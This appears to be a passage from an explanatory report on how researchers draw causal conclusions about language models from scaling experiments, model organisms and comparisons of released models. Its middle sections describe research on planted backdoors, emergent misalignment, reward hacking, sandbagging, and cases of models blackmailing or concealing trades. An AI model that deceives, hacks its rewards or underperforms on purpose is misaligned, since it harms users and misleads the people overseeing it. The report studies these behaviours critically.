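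That success was for a single recipe at increasing sizes. The effect of a treatment is the difference in results between two recipes, and several teams have found that a scaling law holds only while the mix of training data stays the same. Researchers who study a filter therefore need to fit separate curves for filtered and unfiltered models and subtract one prediction from the other. If each prediction could be off by 1 percent and the filter changes the loss by only half a percent, they may not be able to tell whether the filter raises or lowers the loss. The effect may also grow with model size. For example, the advantage of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, over older designs grows as models get larger.

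Predicting a test score is usually harder than predicting the loss. The loss averages over a huge number of words, and every small improvement in the model's predictions lowers it a little. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets no credit until it rates the right answer above all the wrong ones. This effect can be stronger on tasks with many steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If larger models raise the chance of getting each step right from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. A researcher who saw only the first two results might not expect the third.

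Magnusson and colleagues deal with this by adding a second curve, which converts the loss into a score:

Acc(*L*) = *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. *L*₀ determines where the steep part lies, and *k* determines how steep it is. Small models that score near chance all lie on one of the flat ends, so their scores provide little information about *L*₀ or *k*. On the steep part, a small error in a model's predicted loss can produce a large error in its predicted score.

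*DataDecide* tested eight versions of scaling-law prediction, and none chose datasets more accurately than ranking them at one small model size with the same compute. In principle scaling laws should have an advantage because, unlike a ranking at one size, they can predict that a dataset which starts behind will later overtake another. The curves did cross frequently, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

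Results elsewhere are mixed. König and colleagues cite one paper that successfully predicted test scores (Krajewski et al., 2025) and another with less encouraging findings (Lourie et al., 2025). They also cite Koh et al. (2026), which examines whether results from small models can predict scores on reasoning tests.

### Abilities that small models lack

Some abilities seem to be absent below a certain model size and appear above it, which researchers call emergence. In *Train Once, Answer All*, for example, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of their models' training data with artificial school mathematics problems and then tested the models on similar problems. Models with 546 million parameters or more learned to solve some of them, but a model with 179 million did not. A laboratory that had trained only models of the smallest size would have concluded that the extra problems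 had no effect. Repeating the experiment with more random seeds would not have changed that conclusion, because it was correct for models of that size.

The model size needed to produce an effect varies by outcome. In the same study, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase, and this attack already worked at 179 million parameters.

How sudden an ability seems depends partly on how researchers measure it. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) observed that scores that count answers only as right or wrong can jump even while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Magnusson and colleagues draw on this work in *DataDecide*, where small models failed so often on two programming tests that their scores were useless for ranking datasets. When the team instead used the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, the small models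 picked the better dataset about 80 percent of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise found two tests on which small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still closely tracked those of the larger models.

Switching to probabilities did not help on two mathematics tests, where the small models' rankings stayed close to chance. The switch can therefore reveal an ability earlier, but researchers cannot count on it. This is a serious problem for regulation because very small models lack the abilities that cause most concern, such as planning and carrying out a long cyberattack. A filter or other safeguard can't reduce an ability that is absent, so a small experiment would find no effect even if the safeguard would work on a large model.

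### How much one small experiment should count

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether training on filtered data makes large models safer, and a small experiment indicates that it does. Suppose also that such experiments are right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. The probability of this result is then 0.8 if filtering works at full scale and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 4. The regulator multiplies the initial odds by this ratio to get the updated odds. A regulator who initially thought filtering had a 50 percent chance of working at full scale has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. One who started at 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

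A second small experiment with the same result would multiply the odds by 4 again only if its errors were independent of the first experiment's. They are unlikely to be, because applying either result to large models means assuming that small models behave like large ones. If that assumption is false for the filter in question, both results will probably be wrong for large models.

An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 8 chance that small and large models respond to the filter in opposite ways. Suppose also that each experiment has a 1 in 10 chance of misreading the effect at its own size because of noise. One small experiment is then right 80 percent of the time, as before:

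(7/8 × 9/10) + (1/8 × 1/10) = 0.80

The chance that two small experiments both give the right answer is (7/8 × 0.9²) + (1/8 × 0.1²) = 0.71, and the chance that both give the wrong one is (7/8 × 0.1²) + (1/8 × 0.9²) = 0.11. Together they give a likelihood ratio of 0.71/0.11, or about 6.5, instead of the 16 they would give if their errors were independent. The second experiment multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Even an unlimited number of small experiments could not raise the ratio above 7, because they would remove the noise but leave the 1 in 8 chance that size reverses the effect.

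| Experiments that agree | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50 percent | Starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small | 4 | 80 | 50 |
| Two small, if their errors were independent | 16 | 94 | 80 |
| Two small, with the shared risk | 6.5 | 87 | 62 |
| Any number of small, with the shared risk | at most 7 | 88 | 64 |
| One small and one at full scale | 36 | 97 | 90 |

The last row assumes that the full-scale experiment also has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong about the effect, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9. This experiment adds much more evidence than another small one would because it doesn't depend on the assumption about size.

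The ratio for real evidence would rarely be exactly 4, because the 80 percent in *DataDecide* is an average over easy and difficult comparisons. A gap between two small models should count for more if it is many times larger than the noise, and for very little if it is smaller than the noise. The 80 percent figure also comes from comparing general test scores at sizes up to 1 billion parameters, so it is only a rough guide to how often small experiments would be right about a safeguard in a frontier model, and the true rate could be lower.

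### Confirmation at full scale

König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check results from small models with additional runs at a larger scale. If the budget is limited, it would be sensible to screen many treatments on small models and confirm at that scale only the few on which an important decision depends. A developer that trains a frontier model already pays for one version, but training a second version without the treatment still adds an enormous cost.

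To save compute, researchers can compromise by keeping the full number of parameters but training on less text, or by applying the treatment to a full-size model that has already finished pretraining. The second option removes the difference in size but changes the treatment, so it threatens construct validity instead of external validity.

König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a model memorises, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text several times. In pretraining, however, a model typically sees each document once and tends to forget what it saw early on. Fine-tuning therefore exaggerates how much private information leaks. A developer or regulator who relied on such results might sacrifice performance unnecessarily to protect privacy.

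### Many experiments in one large run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost differently, by running several experiments on the same model. They retrained an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments that together altered 1.8 percent of the training data. They repeated this with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers made the comparison within a single model by adding the answers to some test questions to its training data and leaving out the answers to others. Questions whose answers appeared four times gained about 1 percentage point, while those whose answers appeared 144 times gained 19. Because the treated and untreated units are questions, a single training run can supply thousands of them. The researchers were also able to reproduce the main findings of five earlier studies this way,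 although each of those findings came from separate training runs.

The difficulty is that all these questions share one set of parameters. When training on one document changes the parameters, it can affect how the model handles every other document, which is another case of interference. For several experiments to share a run, the outcome of each must not depend on which others are present. Bordt and Pawelczyk write this condition as

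*Yᵢ*^{*i*} = *Yᵢ*^({*i*} ∪ *T*), in distribution

where *Yᵢ* is the outcome of experiment *i*, the superscript lists the experiments included in the run, and *T* is any set of the others.

They devised a test of this condition that researchers can run before the main training begins. The researchers take a saved copy of a partly trained model, train it briefly on text in which about 1 percent comes from a single experiment, and then measure the outcomes of all ten. They repeat this for each experiment and once more with all of them together. To check that the test can detect interference, they also tried it on a group of standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised scores on the harder ARC Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so those two would not be independent. They found no significant interference among the ten experiments.

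The result is reassuring but incomplete. The test did not suit one of the ten experiments, which concerned text that a model can reproduce word for word. It also used brief training from one saved copy and mostly covered one experiment at a time, so it could have missed interactions that involve several experiments or build up slowly. As a further check, the researchers compared their finished model with the original, which other developers had trained without the experiments. Their model scored 55.2 percent and the original scored 55.5 percent on 10,000 questions that none of the experiments involved.

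This approach works best for changes that affect a small part of the training data, such as poisoned documents or private records. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that altering a large share of the data may change the model's overall behaviour and disturb the other experiments. Filters like those of O'Brien and colleagues remove a much larger share than these ten experiments altered, and they affect the whole model, so measuring their effect still requires at least one filtered and one unfiltered model.

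For the questions it suits, the approach could produce evidence from a frontier model at little additional cost if a developer agreed to include the experiments. Apertus, an open model released in 2025, is a precedent, since its developers built controlled experiments into its training. A company is unlikely to plant a working backdoor in a product it means to sell, but it could use a harmless trigger or invented facts instead. It would also have to test again for interference between experiments, because Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of their interventions generally increased with model size, and effects on neighbouring experiments might increase too.

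## Does a behaviour induced on purpose stand in for one that arises by itself?

An experiment on a full-size model can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the privacy studies that replace pretraining with repeated fine-tuning use a model of the right size but overestimate leakage. König and colleagues call such a substitute a proxy treatment. Researchers also use proxies for outcomes. To save money, they sometimes estimate a model's score on a long test from a small subset of the questions, but these estimates fail for the most capable models, which are probably the ones a regulator cares about most.

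With enough money, researchers could check either proxy against the original. Such a check is harder for behaviours such as deception, because nobody has a collection of ordinary models known to deceive. Researchers therefore induce the behaviour on purpose and study the result.

### How researchers make a model organism

Biologists study model organisms, such as mice and fruit flies, partly to learn about people. AI researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. They usually start with a finished model and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples. These may be conversations in which the assistant already behaves badly, invented documents that take the behaviour for granted, or pairs of answers with the worse one marked as better. They then check that the new model shows the behaviour when intended and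 not otherwise.

The main advantage of a model organism, a model deliberately given a particular behaviour, is that researchers know what there is to find. If an auditor examines a commercial model and finds no hidden behaviour, there may be none, or the auditor may have missed it. Researchers can also apply a remedy to a model organism and measure the behaviour before and after. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses model organisms because in ordinary models the truth is often unknown and confounders are difficult to control.

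Internal validity is strong because the model organism and its parent model differ only in the extra training. It is less clear whether the planted behaviour resembles one that arises by itself.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. For instance, it suggested to a user who was tired of their husband that having him killed could be a fresh start. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), 20 percent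 of the trained model's responses were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

Fine-tuning on any code might make a model worse at conversation, so the experiment needs a control trained on secure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared three versions of each of four large models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. Alignment scores fell in all four models after fine-tuning on insecure code.

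Betley and colleagues also used a subtler control, in which the code was still insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. They found no broad misbehaviour in models trained on these examples. This suggested that the flaws alone did not cause the misbehaviour, and that what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions mattered. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), a team that included four of the original researchers, later qualified this result in *Conditional misalignment*. They found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after the educational training, but mostly showed it when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. The original test lacked those cues, which partly explains why it found no broad misbehaviour.

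The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Turner and colleagues (2025) then made simpler versions of the organism and found the effect across model families and sizes. It appeared even when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny add-on to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), organisms narrowly trained on medicine, finance and sports each gave 1,344 answers, of which 27, 35 and 27 percent were misaligned.

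### What the rates measure

These percentages are hard to compare. In most of the studies, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the resulting rate depends on the judging model, the thresholds and the questions, of which some studies use fewer than ten.

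The result also depends on the model. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment, misalignment rose on all six tests, including by 13 percentage points on a general alignment test and 23 on a test of deception. The paper also cites an earlier finding that insecure code caused no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, an open model.

Domingues and colleagues tried to make the measurements comparable. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 questions. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning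 in general can explain the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so individual results may partly reflect the random seed.

Even a controlled experiment can contain a confounder if the two sets of training data differ in more than one respect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial result in which a handful of good examples almost immediately cured a misaligned model, and traces most of this effect to the length of the responses. After removing the difference in length while keeping the meaning the same, the researchers could again move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A developer that trusted the first result would have greatly overestimated how easy misalignment was to reverse.

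### Closer to ordinary training

A commercial developer is more likely to let some bad examples slip into a large, mostly harmless dataset than to fine-tune a product entirely on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, using at least three random seeds for each. Even when only 10 percent of the examples were harmless, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In every mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent.

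The standard questions were misleading, though. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22 percent for GPT-4o and 31 percent for GPT-4.1 with only 20 percent insecure code. A model trained purely on bad code is therefore a poor stand-in for one trained on mixed data. It misbehaves almost anywhere, whereas the mixed-data model may misbehave only in contexts that resemble the bad part of its training, so a test designed around the first could miss the problem in the second.

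Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer still to ordinary training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how repeated training can broaden such a shortcut into a general habit of pursuing whatever the scoring rewards. In Anthropic's study, a model learned to hack coding tasks from the company's real training process and then misbehaved in other ways that nobody had rewarded.

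In this study the researchers did not write the bad answers themselves, which removes the most artificial part of the earlier experiments. But they did give the model knowledge of hacking techniques in advance, through invented documents or instructions, and they chose the tasks it trained on. The study is therefore evidence of what can happen once a model learns to hack its training tasks. It doesn't show how often a model would discover the hacks unaided, or how often a developer would fail to notice and correct them.

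Tests of inoculation prompting, a remedy that Anthropic went on to use in its own training, show how much the choice of proxy treatment can matter. The remedy tells the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that the behaviour fits a well-meaning assistant. Dubiński and colleagues tested it with ordinary fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than reinforcement learning. The prompts stopped misbehaviour on the standard questions but not on questions that resembled the training prompts. When the researchers trained the model on its own outputs, which made the fine-tuning more like reinforcement learning, less of this misbehaviour remained, though some did. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore probably made the remedy look weaker than it is.

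### The same behaviour, different organisms

Researchers normally judge a model organism by whether it shows the intended behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough. They built 61 organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters, using seven training methods to install three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they applied tools designed to discover a hidden behaviour from a model's internal activity.

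The results varied greatly with the training method. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It led to the correct quirk 41 percent of the time on average, but only 11 percent of the time under the most realistic of the seven training methods, in which the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. Retraining the cake organisms with the data in a different order changed little, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also could not correct for the training method with a simple adjustment, because the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the base model.

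One possible reason is that training an organism can damage it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe two of the cake organisms that showed their quirk equally often, about 71 percent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other lapsed into repeating itself. They propose that a realistic organism should meet three criteria:

- It shows the target behaviour when the trigger is present, and not when it is absent.
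- It keeps the general knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from.
- Its writing and internal activity carry no obvious traces of the special training.

When they applied these criteria to 80 organisms from another collection, conversational quality averaged 86 percent of the original model's, but the naturalness of the written reasoning averaged only 47 percent. Across 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues built, a simple tool that translates internal activity into words revealed more about the quirk when the organism had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

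An unrealistic organism can therefore bias a test of an auditing tool in either direction. Traces of narrow training make a behaviour easier to find than it would be in practice, and general damage to the model can make it harder. In a third set of organisms, trained to show demographic biases in medical reasoning, even the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that researchers could tune organisms to satisfy the criteria without making them realistic. The criteria also depend on the assumption that a realistic organism resembles its parent model in most respects. That assumption is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without examples of models that went wrong by themselves.

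### Testing a remedy on an organism

Africa and Mani used organisms to test consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases a question or samples its answer again. Developers often treat this training as harmless. They applied seven versions of it to organisms with four kinds of fault, in 602 runs. The standard deviation of the effects was often larger than the mean, so Africa and Mani mainly reported how often misbehaviour fell. Across all seven versions, it fell in 72 percent of runs for emergent misalignment, 63 percent for reward hacking and 50 percent for reliance on misleading patterns in the data, but only 25 percent for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

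Researchers can estimate a remedy's average effect even when its effects vary widely. Suppose a remedy lowers misbehaviour by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 100 runs, the standard error of that average is 20/√100 = 2 points, so the average benefit is clear. But if the effects follow a bell curve, the remedy will make the behaviour worse in about 31 percent of runs. A developer that applies the remedy once to one model needs to know the spread as much as the average.

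The sycophancy result also contradicts earlier work, in which two of the seven methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models each study started with. The earlier researchers used ordinary models, whose answers were mostly sound, so making them more consistent reinforced good behaviour, whereas the organisms were already sycophantic and became more so. Among the Llama models Africa and Mani compared, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in those with no prior training as assistants and hardly changed in those with such training. Before applying the finding, a developer would have to know which of these models its own resembles.

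A remedy can also look more effective on a model organism than it would be on a natural fault. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy found that further harmless fine-tuning could erase a behaviour installed by earlier fine-tuning, while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour survived better when other kinds of training had helped to install it. A natural fault that develops over long and varied training may therefore be harder to remove than the planted one used to test the remedy.

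### The dispute over scheming

Researchers can also induce a behaviour by prompting an ordinary model with an invented situation. Much of the evidence for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically, comes from such experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced striking anecdotes until Herb Terrace systematically recorded his chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its findings in exaggerated terms.

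One example is a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Researchers instructed the treatment group to answer certain hazardous questions wrongly and the control group to answer correctly. The models did as instructed. This is good evidence that models can underperform selectively, but it is little evidence about whether they tend to, because a model that was only following instructions would produce the same result.

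In another experiment, a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had removed its other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with the same structure but a harmless story. Researchers could instruct a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers as much here as it does between obeying a shutdown command and finishing its task, the wavering is a response to conflicting instructions, not evidence of a wish to survive.

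Some of the researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticise had made only modest claims. Those who showed a model concealing an insider trade from its manager called their single example an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in practice. This is a fair reply to the complaint about frequency, but it doesn't answer the complaint about controls, because an example doesn't prove that scheming exists unless the researchers have excluded simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they note that more studies now include controls and analyses planned in advance.

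The emergent-misalignment experiments meet some of these objections. Nobody instructed GPT-4o to recommend murder, and control models trained on harmless data did not behave that way. This evidence is better controlled, but it concerns shocking advice given openly rather than the covert pursuit of a goal.

A control can also show that the obvious explanation of a result is incomplete. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, and it did the same for only 10 percent of other questions. When they added a sentence to each training example stating that the assistant always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 95 percent. Adding a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes instead raised it from 10 to 63 percent, which they cannot explain. Without that control, they would have credited the whole increase to the model learning the stated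 rule.

### From possible to likely

Like the poisoning experiments, the insecure-code experiments refute a general claim, here that narrow fine-tuning has only narrow effects. Similarly, if a remedy fails on even one realistic model organism, a regulator should not accept the claim that it removes misalignment. A success supports only the much weaker conclusion that the remedy works on that organism and perhaps on others made in the same way.

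The rate of misbehaviour in an organism is not the probability that an ordinary model will turn out misaligned. Betley and colleagues' 20 percent is the share of bad answers from a model that they had trained on nothing but insecure code. To estimate how many ordinary models develop the fault, researchers would have to examine models that nobody had trained to have it, and there are few frontier models to examine. Suppose that they tested ten, that the test never missed the fault and that all ten passed. If 26 percent of such models had the fault, a clean result would still occur about one time in twenty:

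(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

If ten models show no fault when tested, as many as a quarter of models could still have it, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Lowering that limit to 3 percent would take about 100 clean results. Both figures assume that the models are independent of one another, which is doubtful when developers use similar data and methods.

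## What can comparisons of released models establish?

Companies and academic groups have released hundreds of language models, often with details of their size, training data and scores on standard tests. Researchers who cannot afford to train large models can compare these, treating each model as one observation, much as an economist might treat a country. In one such comparison, researchers concluded that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient within a decade. If that is right and the trend continues, a law that covers only models trained with a certain amount of computing power will soon fail to cover models as capable as those it was meant for. In controlled experiments on small models, the gain was less than tenfold, and researchers still disagree about how much of the gap they can explain.

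### Each model as one observation

The usual tool is regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one characteristic while the other recorded characteristics stay the same. In a simple form, the equation for progress in language models is

ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − γ(*Y* − *Y*₀)

where *L* is a model's error in predicting text, *D* is the size of its training dataset, and *Y* is its year of publication, counted from a reference year *Y*₀. Researchers find *B*, β and γ by fitting the equation to the data. β measures how quickly the error falls as datasets grow, and γ measures how quickly it falls from year to year among models with equal amounts of data. The ratio γ/β converts a year's improvement into the extra data that would have achieved the same result. If β were 0.1 and γ were 0.05, the ratio would be 0.5, and a year of progress would be worth having e^0.5, or about 1.65,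 times as much data.

The great advantage of this method is that researchers can use full-scale models that somebody else has paid for. The comparison behind the figure of 22,000, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), covered models whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude.

But there are few well-documented models. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400, and only about 231 came with the test error, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data they needed. Several models often came from the same paper and shared the same methods, so they were not independent observations. The team therefore used at most three from each paper in its main analysis.

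Developers also keep much of the relevant information secret, including the training compute of many leading models. With so few data points, estimates can be absurd. Anson Ho later gave an example in a newsletter for Epoch AI, a research organisation. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. Results also differ between families of models. One estimate from 2025 put the gain at about 6 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 50 across families.

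The most serious problem is confounding by calendar time. Between 2014 and 2023, developers changed their architectures, cleaned their data more thoroughly, split text into tokens differently and spent far more on computing power. Because these changes overlapped, the regression cannot easily separate their effects. The coefficient γ is meant to measure better algorithms, but it also includes any other improvement over time that the equation leaves out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better algorithms from better data, and that compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate.

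### Training on the test task

Newer models may also do better because their developers prepared them for the test. Developers know which tests people will use to compare their products, and many have begun to add material similar to those tests to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from leaking the test questions and do not consider it malpractice. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction but describes both practices as cheating. The developers' motive does not matter for a causal comparison, because either way the score can rise without a matching rise in the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

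Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined several tests, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Developers might have found better ways to turn compute into knowledge, or the newer models might have been better prepared for the test. To distinguish these explanations, they gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to the test, then tested the models again. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model scores 45 percent and a new one 60, and both score 63 after the extra training. The original 15-point gap would then be due to preparation. In the actual study, old and new models followed the same scaling law after the extra training.

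Once every model had been trained on practice examples, accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that most cases of emergence disappeared, including some that a change of scoring method could not explain. A larger model may therefore have seemed to acquire a new ability only because its training data included enough examples for it to recognise the test's format. The same confounder can distort comparisons between developers, since one model family may look better than another only because its training data contained more such examples.

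This correction adds a small experiment to an observational study, and it depends on the assumption that the same practice leaves every model equally well prepared. That assumption might fail if a model with a different architecture learns more slowly from the same material, or if the material is too little to make up for what one developer added during pretraining. The adjustment could also remove a real improvement. Adding a great deal of mathematics to the training data may make a model better at mathematics in general, and giving rival models the same practice would hide that. A regulator who wants to know what a released model can do should also look at the unadjusted score, because users will get the model with its preparation included.

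Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Developers have less reason to prepare models for these tests than for an exam. But Ho and colleagues warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of running them over time, which would also look like progress.

### Where the factor of 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues fitted a longer version of the equation above, with separate terms for parameter count and amount of data. They compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each version predicted that model's performance. Their preferred version implied that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

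The data are compatible with the required compute halving every 4.5, 8.4 or 14.3 months, and these rates compound to very different totals. Over ten years, halving every 14.3 months reduces the required compute by a factor of about 340, every 8.4 months by about 20,000, and every 4.5 months by more than 100 million.

The published figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation of the trend from 2014 to 2023, although others often quote it for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call it naive. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their dataset, partly because early researchers did not train models with enough compute to allow such a comparison. They also warned that some innovations may help only large models. If so, modern methods could not make a tiny model perform like a huge one from a few years earlier.

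### Removing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Calendar time cannot confound this kind of experiment, which is called an ablation.

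Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, made training 1.17 times more efficient. A newer way of representing word order improved efficiency by 44 percent, and changing the learning rate schedule affected efficiency by less than 5 percent. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an innovation tended to report much larger gains from it than later papers that used the innovation only for comparison. A regulator who added up developers' own claims would therefore probably overestimate progress.

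Even the measured gains cannot simply be multiplied together. When the researchers replaced four components at once to imitate an early transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times more efficient than the imitation, although multiplying the separate gains gives about 3.5 times. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

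Together, the changes the team tested at this scale made the modern transformer 7.9 times more efficient than a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older architecture it replaced. Published estimates give further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76. The estimate from released models is about 290 times larger.

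### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation when they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. At one level of error the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, but at a stricter level, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times less. They fitted a scaling law to each architecture:

transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 *C*^(−0.093)

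LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 *C*^(−0.067)

*C* is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model could remove. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute *C*. Dividing that amount by *C* gives the transformer's advantage, which grows in proportion to *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. An experiment at one small size would measure a modest gain and miss this growth.

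Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they put at roughly the compute frontier in 2023, and estimated that an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage over an LSTM at that scale. The effect of a second change, in how developers divide a computing budget between parameters and data, also depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that developers should increase data at the same rate as parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas, without training any models for this step, that the switch gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 frontier.

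The remaining innovations contribute a factor of about 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes have a combined factor of about 1,309, so they account for 88 percent of the total (ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88). A factor of 6.5 still separates the total from 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations they did not test.

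This reconciliation depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves must hold over another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 percent larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. A cruder version of this check, which also shifts the fitted curve away from the experimental results, gives a range from 17 to 2.16 million. Developers also spent years learning to train very large transformers, but nobody did the same for LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

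Even if the total is right, the two studies differ on what produced it. Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models that using the transformer was equivalent to having 6.6 times as much compute at 10²² operations, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.2. Gundlach and colleagues' figure at a similar scale is 352 times. Ho and colleagues compared transformers with all other architectures in their dataset, while Gundlach and colleagues compared them with a single early LSTM, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than fifty times.

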